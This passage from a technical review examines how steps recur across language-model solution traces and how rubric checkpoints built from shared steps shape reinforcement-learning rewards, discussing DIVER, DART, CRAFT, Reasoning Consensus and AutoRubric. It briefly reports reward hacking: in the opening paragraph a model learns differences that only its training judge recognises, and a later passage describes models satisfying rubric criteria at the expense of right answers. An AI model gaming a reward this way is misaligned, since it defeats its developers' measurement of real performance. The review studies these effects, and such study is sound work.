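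More varied text doesn't guarantee more varied approaches. Lee and colleagues examined DIVER, a training method that rewards differences between a model's solutions, and found that 80.6% of the increase in textual variety came from solutions that used the same approach. They then rewarded the model for the number of approaches that a judge model counted. A second judge, not used in training, counted only 1.43 to 1.50 approaches per sixteen solutions, compared with 1.79 after plain GRPO. The model had apparently learned to produce differences that only the first judge recognised.

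Li and colleagues' remedy may face a similar difficulty. They sample 128 traces per problem from the original model, keep the correct ones, and select those that are furthest apart according to an embedding, a numerical summary of a text's meaning. Lee and colleagues found that such distances often rate two paraphrases of one approach as further apart than two different approaches. Lee and colleagues build a varied set more directly. A strong model proposes four approaches to a problem, another model tries to solve it by each of them, and a judge checks that the successful approaches differ.

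Using several models also increases the variety of methods found, up to a point. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the solutions people had posted on a maths website for 80 competition problems into 217 strategies. They then asked Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to solve each problem in as many distinct ways as possible. Each model could solve at least 95% of the problems when asked for one solution, but each found only 46% to 69% of the human strategies. Together they found 80.6%, along with 50 valid strategies not in the human set. Repeating the request brought diminishing returns, and on a subset of 20 problems the best model had found 39 of 55 human strategies after three runs.

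None of the four models produced the remaining 42 strategies that people had written down. Any of these could lack a step that appears in every strategy the models listed.

Another option is to search for an alternative at a particular point in a trace. Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, developed a method of this kind, called DART, to obtain training data for problems that a model usually gets wrong. It begins with a failed trace, which the model divides into steps. DART then scores each step $s^j$, the $j$-th in the trace, by how improbable its tokens were, divided by its position:

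$$u(s^j)=-\frac{1}{j}\sum_i \log p(s^j_i\mid \text{problem and all earlier text})$$

Early steps where the model was unsure score highest. For each selected step, DART gives the model the problem, the preceding steps, the step itself and the correct answer, and prompts it to write a replacement that takes a fundamentally different approach without revealing the answer. The model then finishes the solution from the replacement without seeing the answer, and DART keeps the trace if its final answer is right.

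Aichberger and colleagues took 6,200 problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed on its default attempt, allowed about eight further traces for each, and counted how many problems gained at least one correct trace. DART recovered 2,971 problems, while ordinary sampling recovered 2,168. Supplying the correct answer helped but wasn't essential. In a smaller test, versions without the answer also recovered more problems than resampling the same steps did. Such a method could supply correct traces for some of the hard problems that AutoRubric leaves without checkpoints.

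The traces would be unsuitable for measuring recurrence. They share their opening steps with a failed attempt, and each new proposal for a step depends on the earlier ones, so how often a step appears reflects the search as well as the model's tendencies. They are more useful for finding a sound trace that omits the step, since such a trace shows that the step is unnecessary regardless of how it was produced.

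The number of recovered problems also does not show how many new routes DART found, as Aichberger and colleagues note. In one of their examples, the problem gives sin(*a* + *b*) = 3/5 and cos(*a* + *b*) = 4/5 and asks for tan((*a* + *b*)/2). In the failed trace, the model first proposes the half-angle formula. DART replaces that step with a calculation of tan(*a* + *b*) = 3/4. The model then continues with the half-angle formula and reaches the correct answer, 1/3, without using the 3/4.

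## Matching and counting the same step across solutions

Counting how often a step recurs across solutions requires deciding where each step begins and ends and when two differently worded steps are the same. Neither decision has a standard answer, and either can change the count a great deal.

### Cutting a trace into steps

Most researchers split a trace at its blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). Reasoning models tend to leave a blank line between thoughts, so this method takes little compute and gives the same result every time. There is little direct evidence that it is the right way to divide a trace into steps. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that few studies have tested segmentation methods, and *TRACES* (2026) reviews four such methods without finding an agreed definition of a step.

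The number of steps depends heavily on how a trace is divided. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) classified each piece of a trace by the kind of thinking it contained and found that 82.2% of paragraphs contained just one kind. On a sample of 100 traces, dividing by sentence instead of by paragraph raised the average number of pieces per trace from 111.7 to 182.3.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, argue that splitting at blank lines often produces fragments too small to make sense alone, so they have a language model group neighbouring fragments into larger steps. The model groups them differently from run to run, so they generate several groupings and keep the one that scores best on coherence within steps, contrast between neighbouring steps, and typical step length. *StepWiser* (2025) gives a model rules for splitting the trace by purpose,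 so a new step begins when the trace moves from, for example, solving for a variable to checking the answer. A model that inserts step markers itself may also change the text, as *Reasoning Jury* warns.

Solutions can also be split into steps at cue words, which takes less compute. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, split at words such as "Therefore", "However" and "Wait", and join any piece shorter than 100 characters to the next. On 545 traces from one model, 91.5% of the resulting steps matched a segmentation by GPT-5 Mini, and almost all the rest were too long. They had also tried grouping sentences by their embeddings, but the embeddings often reflected sentence length and stock phrases more than the reasoning.

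How a trace is divided into steps affects how often a step appears to recur, because matching programs usually compare whole steps. If one trace sets up and solves an equation in a single paragraph and another does so in two, the program may find no match even though the working is identical. Repeats within a trace can also inflate the count, so a trace that states a result three times should count only once. Banfi and colleagues found that 10.8% of steps belonged to a group of repeats within one trace.

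### How broadly to describe a step

Consider an invented problem. A vertical pole 2 metres tall casts a 3-metre shadow, and a tree nearby casts a 12-metre shadow. How tall is the tree? Two correct traces might read:

- "The pole and the tree form similar triangles with their shadows. Height divided by shadow is 2/3, so the tree is 12 × 2/3 = 8 metres tall."
- "These are similar triangles. The tree's shadow is 12/3 = 4 times as long as the pole's, so the tree is 4 × 2 = 8 metres tall."

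Both traces use similar triangles, so the step "use similar triangles" has a recurrence of 100%. If the description also includes the exact ratio, the traces don't share the step, because one uses 2/3 and the other uses 4.

Both descriptions are accurate, but evidence for the broad one does not support the narrow one. Counting the solutions that use similar triangles cannot justify a checkpoint that requires the ratio 2/3, and such a checkpoint would wrongly penalize the second trace.

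A broad description also makes a claim of necessity harder to test. A third solver might write, without mentioning triangles, that each metre of height casts 1.5 metres of shadow, so the tree is 12/1.5 = 8 metres tall. Under a strict reading, this solution shows that similar triangles are avoidable. It could also be counted as the same idea in other words, but then it's hard to imagine any solution that avoids the step. The step would amount to little more than using the fact that heights and shadows are proportional.

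Published instructions differ on how much detail to keep. The prompt in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) forbids counting a substitution or a calculation as a separate step, which would probably remove both ratios from the comparison. Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, instruct their judge model to treat statements with different numbers as different claims, and to treat a general rule and its application to a case as different claims too, so the two ratios would remain as separate steps.

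*GUT* (2026) describes an entailment test that matches two statements only if a model trained to recognise whether one statement follows from another finds that each follows from the other. "The triangles are similar, with sides in the ratio 1 to 4" implies "the triangles are similar", but not the reverse, so the test keeps them separate. A one-way test would count the detailed statement as an instance of the general one. That seems better suited to checkpoints, since a trace should not fail a checkpoint for being more specific than the checkpoint requires.

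Software agents sometimes work in environments where a program can compare exact states and avoid these judgements, but written solutions offer nothing similar.

### CRAFT

The method that Ling and colleagues use to combine several traces into one is called CRAFT. It samples five traces for a problem and begins by looking for words they have in common. For each word $w$, let $\overline{\mathrm{TF}}(w)$ be its average share of the words in a trace, and $\overline{\mathrm{RF}}(w)$ the share of all steps in the five traces that contain it. The word's score is

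$$\overline{\mathrm{TF}}(w)\,\log\frac{1}{\overline{\mathrm{RF}}(w)}.$$

A word becomes a "consensus term" if its score is above 0.01 and it appears in at least 30% of the steps. Because the 30% rule counts steps rather than traces, a word can appear in every trace and still fail. For example, if five traces have eight steps each and "similar" occurs in exactly one step of each trace, it appears in only 12.5% of the steps. The words that pass, such as "shadow" and "height", recur throughout the solution.

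CRAFT then compares each step with the consensus terms using Jaccard overlap, the number of words two sets share divided by the number of different words in both together:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If the consensus terms are "tree", "pole", "shadow" and "height", the step "tree height / tree shadow = 2/3" shares three of them. Together the two sets contain five different items (the four terms and 2/3), so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The step "12 / 3 = 4" has an overlap of 0.

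CRAFT removes any step whose overlap is more than one standard deviation below the mean for the problem, except the last step of a trace. If the mean were 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.2, the bare calculation would be two standard deviations below the mean, so CRAFT would remove it even if all five traces contained it. The filter therefore selects for typical vocabulary, which is only loosely related to how often a step recurs across traces. In Ling and colleagues' experiments, it removed 4% to 11% of steps.

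The next stage removes far more. A language model reads each trace separately and lists which facts and earlier steps each step directly uses, with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each link. A link's weight is 0.7 times the confidence plus 0.3 times the word overlap between the two linked steps. CRAFT merges the five graphs into one, adds up each link's weights across the traces that contain it, and divides by five. It then drops links that score below 0.3 and any steps left without links.

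One trace can contribute at most 0.2 to a link's score, so a link found in only one trace never survives. Two of the five traces are enough for a "consensus" link if their weights add up to 1.5. This stage removed between 35% and 70% of the remaining steps.

Merging the graphs requires knowing which steps in different traces are the same, and Ling and colleagues explain little about how CRAFT does this. They state that identical steps produce identical nodes, so a simple union of the graphs contains no duplicates. But their prompt gives the model one trace at a time and requests step numbers, without any rule for recognising the same step in another trace. The link weights don't help match steps across traces, because both the confidence and the word overlap concern two steps within one trace. In a test on 500 logic problems with known dependencies, three models extracted links about equally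 well, but that test also covered only links within traces.

Finally, CRAFT produces a new trace. It deletes the weakest link in any loop, orders the remaining steps so that each comes after the steps it depends on, and has the model write them one at a time. The prompts also include the majority answer from the five traces, with a warning that the traces may share a mistake.

CRAFT uses all five traces, whether or not they are correct, because it is meant for problems where nobody has supplied the answer. Its counts therefore estimate how common a step is among all traces, which depends on the wrong ones too:

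$$P(S)=P(S\mid C)\,P(C)+P(S\mid\lnot C)\,P(\lnot C)$$

Take a model that is right 40% of the time. A step found in all of its correct traces and none of its wrong ones appears in 40% of traces overall. A mistake found in all of its wrong traces appears in 60%, so it looks better supported than the good step. (Ling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can amplify shared mistakes.)

### How much of CRAFT's gain comes from agreement

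Ling and colleagues tested CRAFT with two models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on two sets of logic problems and two of competition maths, with 500 problems in each set. CRAFT was more accurate than all twelve alternatives in seven of the eight pairings of model and problem set, and its lead over the best alternative was statistically significant in five. Its largest lead on maths was on OlympiadBench with the Gemini model, where it scored 73.4% and the best alternative scored 65.8%.

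These results would support counting shared steps only if the improvement came from the sharing. Ling and colleagues also ran CRAFT on a single trace, where there is nothing to agree with. Accuracy fell in seven of the eight settings, but by no more than 6.1 percentage points, and in the eighth it rose by 0.6. The results for GPT-5.4-nano show how much of the gain remained:

| Benchmark | Ordinary single trace | CRAFT with one trace | CRAFT with five traces |
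|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic) | 84.6% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 44.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| Omni-MATH (maths) | 33.7% | 48.8% | 54.9% |
| FLD (logic) | 77.0% | 78.4% | 82.8% |

(The first column comes from the main comparison, where the five-trace version scored 63.2% on OlympiadBench, so gaps of two or three points may be noise.)

On three of the four benchmarks, the procedure achieved most of its improvement over an ordinary trace when it was given only one trace. That improvement must come from something other than shared steps, such as the more detailed prompts, the step-by-step rewriting and, on ProofWriter, an extra pass that tries to prove the hypothesis again. On FLD, the fourth benchmark, 4.4 of the 5.8 points gained depended on having five traces. Even those 4.4 points may not come from shared steps, because the model is also given the majority answer while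 it writes.

Removing the graph lowered accuracy in all eight settings, by 0.4 to 9.5 points. Organising steps by their dependencies therefore seems to help, but this is separate from how many traces contain them.

### Reasoning Consensus: counting steps with their premises

Parulekar and colleagues describe their matching procedure in much more detail. Their method, Reasoning Consensus, draws three traces per question from each of four open models, for a total of twelve. A larger model turns each trace into a graph of plans, facts, inferences and a conclusion. It links each step to its premises, the earlier steps that together justify it.

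The method then groups matching steps. It converts each step to an embedding and compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Each step starts in its own group, and the method keeps merging the most similar groups as long as the average similarity between their members is at least 0.55. It splits any group that contains two steps from the same trace. A judge model then reads each group and separates statements that make different claims.

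The same matching applies to premises. If two traces reach the same step from the same premises, the merged graph records one justification and attributes it to both traces. If their premises differ, the graph keeps both justifications.

The weight of a step depends on how many traces contain it and on how well supported its premises are. For a fact with no premises, the weight is the share of traces that state it. For any other step $c$,

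$$W(c)=\alpha(c)\,\max_{h}\,\frac{1}{|P_h|}\sum_{p\in P_h}W(p),$$

where $\alpha(c)$ is the share of traces that contain the step and $P_h$ is one of the sets of premises from which traces derive it. The maximum means that only the best-supported set counts.

A step that appears in all twelve traces has a recurrence of 100%, but its weight depends on which facts the traces derive it from. If every trace derives it from one fact that all twelve state, its weight is 1. If four traces derive it from one fact, four from a second and four from a third, and each fact appears only in the traces that use it, each fact weighs 1/3 and so does the step.

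Recording premises therefore shows whether the traces reached a step in one way or several, which a simple count cannot show. Parulekar and colleagues treat scattered premises as a sign of spurious reasoning and lower the weight. For questions about necessity, scattered premises should more plausibly raise it, since, as Mill argued, varied cases are better evidence than repeated ones. A researcher studying necessity could use the premise links, but not this weight.

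The weight also shrinks with each inference. If the opening fact and every step after it appear in nine of the twelve traces, the fact has a weight of 0.75 and the third inference only 0.32. Parulekar and colleagues point out that competing answers usually lie at similar depths, so the shrinkage does little harm to comparisons between them. But it makes the weight unsuitable for comparing an early step with a late one.

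Premise links could also help identify steps that recur without contributing anything, such as a restated question that no later step uses. The extraction prompt makes this harder because it requires every step to support the conclusion, directly or through other steps. If the model leaves a step unsupported, a repair program attaches it to the nearest earlier fact. Some links may therefore come from the procedure rather than the trace.

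### What Reasoning Consensus found

Parulekar and colleagues tested Reasoning Consensus on 1,619 questions in law, science, medicine, stories and logic. Averaged over three runs, choosing the answer with the highest weight was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a simple vote among the same twelve traces. Two methods in which models read and respond to each other's solutions scored 69.5% and 70.3%. Over the three runs, Reasoning Consensus corrected 110 of the vote's errors and introduced 91 new ones, while using about four times as many tokens.

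Agreement on steps thus added little to agreement on answers, except where the vote was tied. In those cases Reasoning Consensus was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for picking one of the tied answers at random. It also did better than the vote on questions that require expert knowledge. On these, it was right when the vote was wrong 58 times, and the reverse happened 33 times. Parulekar and colleagues suggest that correct traces on such questions tend to cite the same facts and rules.

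In the experiments, correct traces from the same model had an average of 36.9% of their steps in common, and correct traces from different models had 28.5%. Missed matches may account for some of the differences between traces, but some are clearly real. On a physics question about the probability that a measurement gives 0, nine of the twelve traces reached the correct answer, 1/3. Four traces calculated the probability by squaring an inner product, and four by dividing one squared length by another, 2/6. If all eight are among the nine correct traces, each calculation has a recurrence of 44%, so a rule that kept only steps found in more than half of the correct traces would discard both.

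### Errors in matching

Word overlap ignores word order. "The tree is 4 times as tall as the pole" and "The pole is 4 times as tall as the tree" contain the same words, so their overlap is 1 although they contradict each other. "The tree measures 8 metres" and "Its height is 8 m" make the same claim but share only "8" out of nine different words. Ling and colleagues recognise that the measure misses paraphrases. When they replaced it with embeddings, accuracy changed by −3.8 to +1.2 points, with no consistent direction. But final accuracy is a weak test of matching, especially in a method where so much of the gain comes from other sources.

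Embeddings handle paraphrase better, but they can confuse statements that are worded alike. When Parulekar and colleagues accepted the embedding groups without the judge's check, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5%, below the 68.9% for a simple vote in that run. The groups had combined steps such as the same calculation with different numbers. This is a serious fault in maths, where a correct step and a mistake often differ only in their numbers.

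The similarity threshold also has no standard value. *Retrieval-of-Thought* (2025) links steps at a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.55 in Reasoning Consensus, although the same value can be strict for one embedding model and lenient for another. The unit of comparison also affects which steps match. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) compares the full text of each trace up to a given point, so two traces that start differently may not match later even if they take the same step.

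A language model can read both statements in the context of the question, but checking every pair this way takes many calls. Parulekar and colleagues needed 1,247 calls per question to check pairs individually, compared with 16.6 when they gave the model only groups already formed using embeddings. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

Filtering pairs by embedding before judging them misses some matches. The embedding stage ruled out 83.1% of all pairs, and the judge would have accepted 1.7% of those, or about 1.4% of all pairs. Parulekar and colleagues take the 1.7% figure as a sign that few matches are lost, but only 16.9% of pairs remained. Even if the judge accepted all of these, the procedure would find 92% of the matches the judge would accept without the filter. If it accepted a third of them, the procedure would find 80%.

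Human raters also checked 90 pairs of steps. They agreed with 98% of the decisions to keep steps apart but only 83% of the decisions to merge, even though the judge was a capable model with a strict prompt. When a much smaller model did both the extraction and the judging, accuracy fell to 68.3%, slightly below the simple vote.

Missed matches can also change a result. On one logic question, seven traces concluded "uncertain" and five concluded "true". The seven traces worded their conclusions so differently that the method matched only three of them, but it matched four of the five that concluded "true". It therefore chose "true" over the majority answer.

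Matching errors matter most when a count is close to unanimous. If seven of eight correct traces contain a step, one false merge raises the count to eight and hides the exception. One missed match makes a step that all eight contain look optional. In a sample this small, it is worth reading the trace counted as lacking the step and checking that the matched sentences in the others make the same claim.

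## Turning shared steps into checkpoints for training

AutoRubric uses a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to match and choose the steps. This model reads only text and is much larger than the 7-billion-parameter model being trained. It reads the four to eight correct traces for a problem together and writes a rubric, a list of checkpoints for scoring later attempts. During the main training, a smaller text-only model scores each new attempt against the rubric.

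On average, a rubric has 3.47 checkpoints of about 23 words each. Jia and colleagues contrast these with the "key steps" of an earlier method, R1-VL, which average about three words and can reduce marking to a search for keywords. A full sentence can state what a trace has to establish, but it can also include too many requirements. The longest checkpoint has 198 words. Because the judge marks each checkpoint as met or unmet, a trace that satisfies most of a long checkpoint gets the same credit for it as a trace that satisfies none of it.

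### What the extraction prompt asks for

The prompt for writing a rubric contains the question, the correct answer and the traces, with a warning that some traces may include wrong calculations or unnecessary steps. The model has to check the arithmetic, algebra and geometry in each trace. Where traces give different results for the same calculation, it has to work out which is right. It then lists checkpoints that are correct, contain specific numbers and equations, are "necessary to reach the correct answer" and represent the sound path to the solution. If the traces are too muddled for this, it returns an empty list.

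Recurrence alone doesn't decide which steps go into the rubric. The prompt doesn't request a count of the traces that contain each step, and it sets no minimum. A step found in two of eight traces can become a checkpoint if the model judges it necessary, and the model can leave out a step found in all eight. The prompt requires the model to leave out wrong calculations, even if they appear in every trace.

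The prompt doesn't define "necessary", and the larger model can't test whether a step is necessary by blocking it and checking whether the model in training still succeeds. It could look for a valid solution that avoids the step, which would be evidence about logical necessity, but the prompt doesn't include that instruction. A rubric therefore reflects the larger model's judgment of which steps matter, based partly on what the traces have in common.

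Supplying the answer probably gives that opinion more influence. A model of this size can solve many school-level problems from the text alone. It might write much the same checkpoints from the question, the answer and one worked solution as it does after reading eight solutions.

Its checking is also limited because it cannot see the images that come with the problems. In the door problem, it can confirm that 8.0 divided by 0.4 is 20, but it has to rely on the traces for anything that only the diagram shows. If every trace misreads a diagram in the same way and still reaches the right answer, the misreading can end up in the rubric.

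Asking for specific numbers can also lead to checkpoints that are narrower than what the traces share, such as one that requires the ratio 2/3 in the tree-and-shadow problem.

### Marking an attempt

The judge, gpt-oss-20b, receives the problem, an attempt and the checkpoints. Its instructions tell it to accept mathematically equivalent formulas but to be strict about the names of geometric objects, so a statement about angle OAB cannot stand in for one about angle OAC. An explanation may be implicit, but the attempt has to write out every calculation that a checkpoint requires. The reward combines the judge's marks with the usual check of the answer:

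$$r=\lambda\,r_{\text{ans}}+(1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{rubric}}$$

Here $r_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $r_{\text{rubric}}$ is the share of checkpoints met, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. GRPO then compares these combined rewards within a group of eight attempts, as it would compare answer-only rewards.

Marking a solution against a list of checkpoints is easier than assessing it from scratch. The judge compares one text with another, so it doesn't need the image. In an example from the paper, the judge matched the attempts to the checkpoints correctly even though the checkpoints called two lengths *a* and *b* while the attempts used *x*. Both attempts had the right answer, but one had confused two line segments, and the judge found the mistake using the checkpoints.

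The rule about calculations penalises unwritten steps, such as going directly from 9801 + 99 + 1 to 9901 when a checkpoint requires 9900. This may be one reason AutoRubric's traces became longer than those from answer-only training. Jia and colleagues suggest a related reason, that detailed steps earn reward while a short attempt that only changes the final answer does not.

### Results

Jia and colleagues compared AutoRubric with training on the answer reward alone and with a version whose judge used general criteria for good reasoning instead of checkpoints for each problem. They measured ordinary accuracy and *strict accuracy*, which excludes right answers whose traces support a different conclusion.

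| Reward during training | Accuracy | Strict accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.75% | 47.06% | 6.69 |
| Answer and judge with general criteria | 53.11% | 49.43% | 3.68 |
| Answer and judge with checkpoints (AutoRubric) | 55.26% | 53.24% | 2.02 |

Compared with answer-only training, AutoRubric raised ordinary accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and strict accuracy by 6.2. The judge with general criteria raised strict accuracy by 2.4 points but slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. Judging the reasoning therefore made answers agree better with traces, but only judging with checkpoints also produced more correct answers.

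A lead of 1.5 points is small enough that some of it could be due to chance, but AutoRubric also scored higher than answer-only training under other conditions. With about 2,100 geometry problems from a different dataset as training data, AutoRubric averaged 50.99% and answer-only training averaged 49.67%. With a random tenth of the main training data, the averages were 53.38% and 52.75%, and with all of it they were 55.28% and 53.33%. On the main data, the lead therefore grew from 0.6 to almost 2 points as the model trained on more problems and rubrics.

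The improvement in consistency is easier to see in a separate test on 1,000 problems from MathVerse, a set of maths questions with diagrams. The original model's reasoning contradicted its answer 14.7% of the time. Answer-only training raised this to 21.8%, while AutoRubric training lowered it to 12.6%. Most of AutoRubric's advantage over answer-only training therefore came from avoiding this increase. Each training step took about 40% longer because the judge has to read every attempt.

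Strict accuracy does not measure whether any step is necessary. A trace that computes 99² + 99 + 1 as 9801 + 100 and gets 9901 passes, and so does one that goes through 9900.

Two graduate students also rated 100 randomly chosen rubrics from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) for relevance to the problem and correctness. The average rating was 4.18, and the two raters differed by an average of 0.82 points, a fairly wide gap on a five-point scale. A checkpoint for 9900 would deserve a high rating because the number is correct and relevant, even though a solver can solve the problem without it. To assess logical necessity, the raters would have had to look for a sound solution that fails the checkpoint.

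### Whether the checkpoints need several traces

None of these comparisons varies the number of traces used to build a rubric. Jia and colleagues argue for using several because a single correct trace often contains wrong or needless steps. But their prompt already includes instructions to verify every calculation and keep only what is necessary, which the extracting model could follow with one trace. To test whether several traces help, researchers could give the same model the same prompt with one correct trace per problem, then train on the resulting checkpoints. If the results were as good, the gain would come from specific criteria for each problem, and the recurrence of steps would have contributed little.

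There is some indirect evidence that shared steps could serve as useful checkpoints. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) built rubrics from one reference solution per question, written by OpenAI's o3 model and kept only if its final answer was right. When they trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the rubric reward gave better average results than an answer-only reward. It also beat a reward based on comparing each attempt with the reference answer as a whole. Checkpoints from a single solution can help, then, at least when a strong model writes it. Traces from a 7-billion-parameter model are less reliable, so comparing several of them may be more useful.

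*ConRub-Med* (2026) tests agreement more directly, but it is agreement between models about what a good answer should contain, whereas AutoRubric looks for agreement between solutions. It trained models on medical questions with "consensus" rubrics that drew on several rubric-writing models, and compared these with rubrics from one model at a time. Models trained with the consensus rubrics averaged 49.26 on the medical benchmarks, only 0.33 points above the best single-writer version; the single-writer averages ranged from 47.51 to 48.93. On HealthBench-Hard, one of these benchmarks, the consensus version led every single-writer version by at least 6.69 points, so it must have trailed the best of them on average across the other benchmarks.

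### How a valid alternative loses reward

A rubric does no harm to an unusual solution if its checkpoints hold for every valid route. Trouble starts when a checkpoint describes only the common route. Suppose that the sampled traces for 99² + 99 + 1 all added from left to right, and the extracting model wrote three checkpoints:

1. Calculates 99² = 9801.
2. Adds 99 to get 9900.
3. Adds 1 to 9900 to get 9901.

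Suppose the model in training makes four attempts, with $\lambda=0.5$ as an illustrative value. Two follow the common route. The third adds 99 and 1 first and then computes 9801 + 100, so it meets only the first checkpoint. Its reward is 0.5 for the right answer plus half of 1/3, or 0.67. The fourth follows the common route but makes an error at the end and answers 9910. It meets two checkpoints, so its reward is half of 2/3, or 0.33.

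| Attempt | Checkpoints met | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with answer-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common route, right (two attempts) | 3 of 3 | 1 | +0.90 | +0.58 |
| 9801 + 100 = 9901 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | −0.30 | +0.58 |
| Common route, answers 9910 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 | −1.51 | −1.73 |

With an answer-only reward, the update would make all three correct attempts more likely. With the checkpoints, the 9801 + 100 attempt falls below the group's mean reward of 0.75, so the update makes it less likely, although its reasoning is sound and arguably neater. The update also penalizes the wrong attempt slightly less than it would with the answer-only reward.

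Giving the answer more weight solves the problem in this group. The mean is 0.75 for any $\lambda$, and the alternative attempt earns $\lambda+(1-\lambda)/3$, so its advantage is positive if $\lambda$ is above 0.625.

The weight on the checkpoints makes no difference, however, when every attempt is right. If the fourth attempt had also reached 9901 by the common route, the three common-route attempts would score 1 and the alternative would score $1-\tfrac{2}{3}(1-\lambda)$. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation of the rewards. Lowering the weight shrinks both by the same factor, so the alternative gets an advantage of −1.73 for any $\lambda$ below 1, the same as a wrong answer would get under an answer-only reward if the other three were right.

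In a group of eight, the size AutoRubric uses, a single attempt that takes a different route from the other seven would get an advantage of −2.65. Groups in which every attempt is right are probably common, because AutoRubric writes rubrics only for problems that the model solved in at least half of its sampled attempts. At a success rate of 90%, all eight attempts are right 43% of the time. An answer-only reward would not change the model in these cases.

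The effect could build on itself. If most of a model's traces follow one route, the extracting model turns that route's steps into checkpoints, and training then discourages other routes. Jia and colleagues measured accuracy, consistency and reasoning quality, but not the variety of solutions, so their results don't show how much this happens in practice. Overall accuracy rose, so the benefits evidently outweighed any loss of alternative routes on those benchmarks. A user who needs only one right answer may not notice such a loss until the usual route fails on a problem.

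When Jia and colleagues ask the judge to rate reasoning quality in the AutoRubric paper, they tell it not to penalise unconventional approaches if they are mathematically sound. The separate prompt that produces the training reward has no such instruction.

### Changing the reward

The simplest remedies keep the rubric but limit its influence. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) tested a range of weights for the rubric reward. Every weight outperformed plain GRPO, and accuracy was highest at 0.5. Above that, accuracy declined because the model increasingly learned to satisfy the criteria at the expense of the right answer. This result supports a moderate weight, but the example of the all-correct group shows that such a weight protects alternative routes only when some attempts are wrong.

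*LongTraceRL* (2026) gives its rubric reward only to correct responses, partly to keep wrong ones from being rewarded for mentioning the right things. If the wrong attempt at the sum scored 0, the group's mean would fall to 0.67, the same as the alternative attempt's reward. The alternative's advantage would then be 0, which is better than −0.30 but still worse than the +0.58 it would get if only its answer were rewarded. The rule would change nothing in a group where every response is correct.

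Bi and colleagues go further and allow a solution to depart from the reference. They divide the criteria into factual ones, which cover the final answer and intermediate results, and process ones, which cover the method. The process criteria count only if an attempt misses a factual one, so an attempt that meets every factual criterion gets the full reward even if its method is unexpected. But a different method often produces different intermediate results. If the factual criteria for the sum included 9900, the 9801 + 100 attempt would still miss that criterion.

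### Changing the checkpoints

Another approach is to remove faulty checkpoints before training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has the model that writes a rubric confirm that a trusted reference answer meets every essential criterion. This catches wrong criteria, but a single reference can't reveal optional ones, because a left-to-right solution of the sum still meets the checkpoint for 9900.

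AutoRubric could extend this check with little extra work, since it already has several correct traces for each problem. The judge could mark each trace against the new rubric, and a person or a stronger model could read any trace that failed a checkpoint. If the trace is sound and the step is missing rather than just unstated, the checkpoint could be removed or made one of several accepted options. This check could find only alternatives that appear in the sample.

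AutoRubric's rubrics also stay fixed while the model changes. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) compared fixed rubrics, which the untrained model wrote once for each task, with ones that a model rewrote during training based on its current attempts. Fixed rubrics improved on GRPO at both model sizes tested, and refreshed ones did better still. Refreshing gives a newly discovered route a chance to influence the checkpoints. It wouldn't help a route that had already disappeared from the model's attempts, and if those attempts all used one method, they would provide evidence only for that method.

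### One rubric for each route

A more thorough fix is to have several rubrics per problem and score each attempt by the one that fits it best. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) does this for evaluation, in a benchmark of 283 graduate-level science, engineering and maths problems with expert-verified reference solutions. For 72 of the problems, the experts also accepted a second solution that takes a substantially different path, and 14 of those have a third. The scoring program compares an attempt with each reference separately and keeps the highest score.

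An attempt's score could depend heavily on which reference solution it is compared with. One problem asks for the angular momentum of two rotating masses. A solver can calculate a vector product for each mass or use the inertia tensor, which describes how the mass is distributed. GPT-5.4 (working with an image generator) took the first approach and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second, and both were right. With only one reference solution, one of them would probably have lost marks for its method.

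In the sum example, a second rubric might contain the checkpoints 99² = 9801, 99 + 1 = 100 and 9801 + 100 = 9901. The alternative attempt would then score 1, and its advantage would return to +0.58. The wrong attempt would still score 0.33, because it meets only one of the new checkpoints and would keep its mark from the original rubric.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, automated the whole process for olympiad proofs. They collected human solutions from an online forum, and a language model grouped them by similarity. For each new proof, the model finds the closest group, breaks a reference solution from it into main ideas and smaller steps, distributes seven points among them, and then grades the proof. The average distance from human grades, on a scale of 0 to 7, was as follows:

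| Grading method | MathArena proofs | IMO Shortlist proofs |
|---|---|---|
| No reference solution | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Matching reference, no rubric | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Matching reference and rubric | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Matching reference and rubric based on milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |

Most of the improvement appeared when the grader had a rubric as well as a reference. The most accurate version in the table awards points for milestones, which a proof reaches by establishing the same intermediate statement as the reference or an equivalent one. Mahdavi and colleagues did not include a rubric from a reference that took a different approach, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from matching the approach. They also studied only grading and did not train a model on the grades.

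The added computation during training would be manageable, because the grouping and the rubrics depend only on the problem. A program can prepare them in advance, leaving only the matching and grading for each attempt. Getting enough solutions is harder. Mahdavi and colleagues could choose from many human solutions on the forum, while AutoRubric has between four and eight traces from one model. If seven of those traces take one route and one takes another, the second route's rubric rests on a single trace, with no others to compare it with. In a sample this small, filtering steps by recurrence therefore conflicts with covering rare routes.

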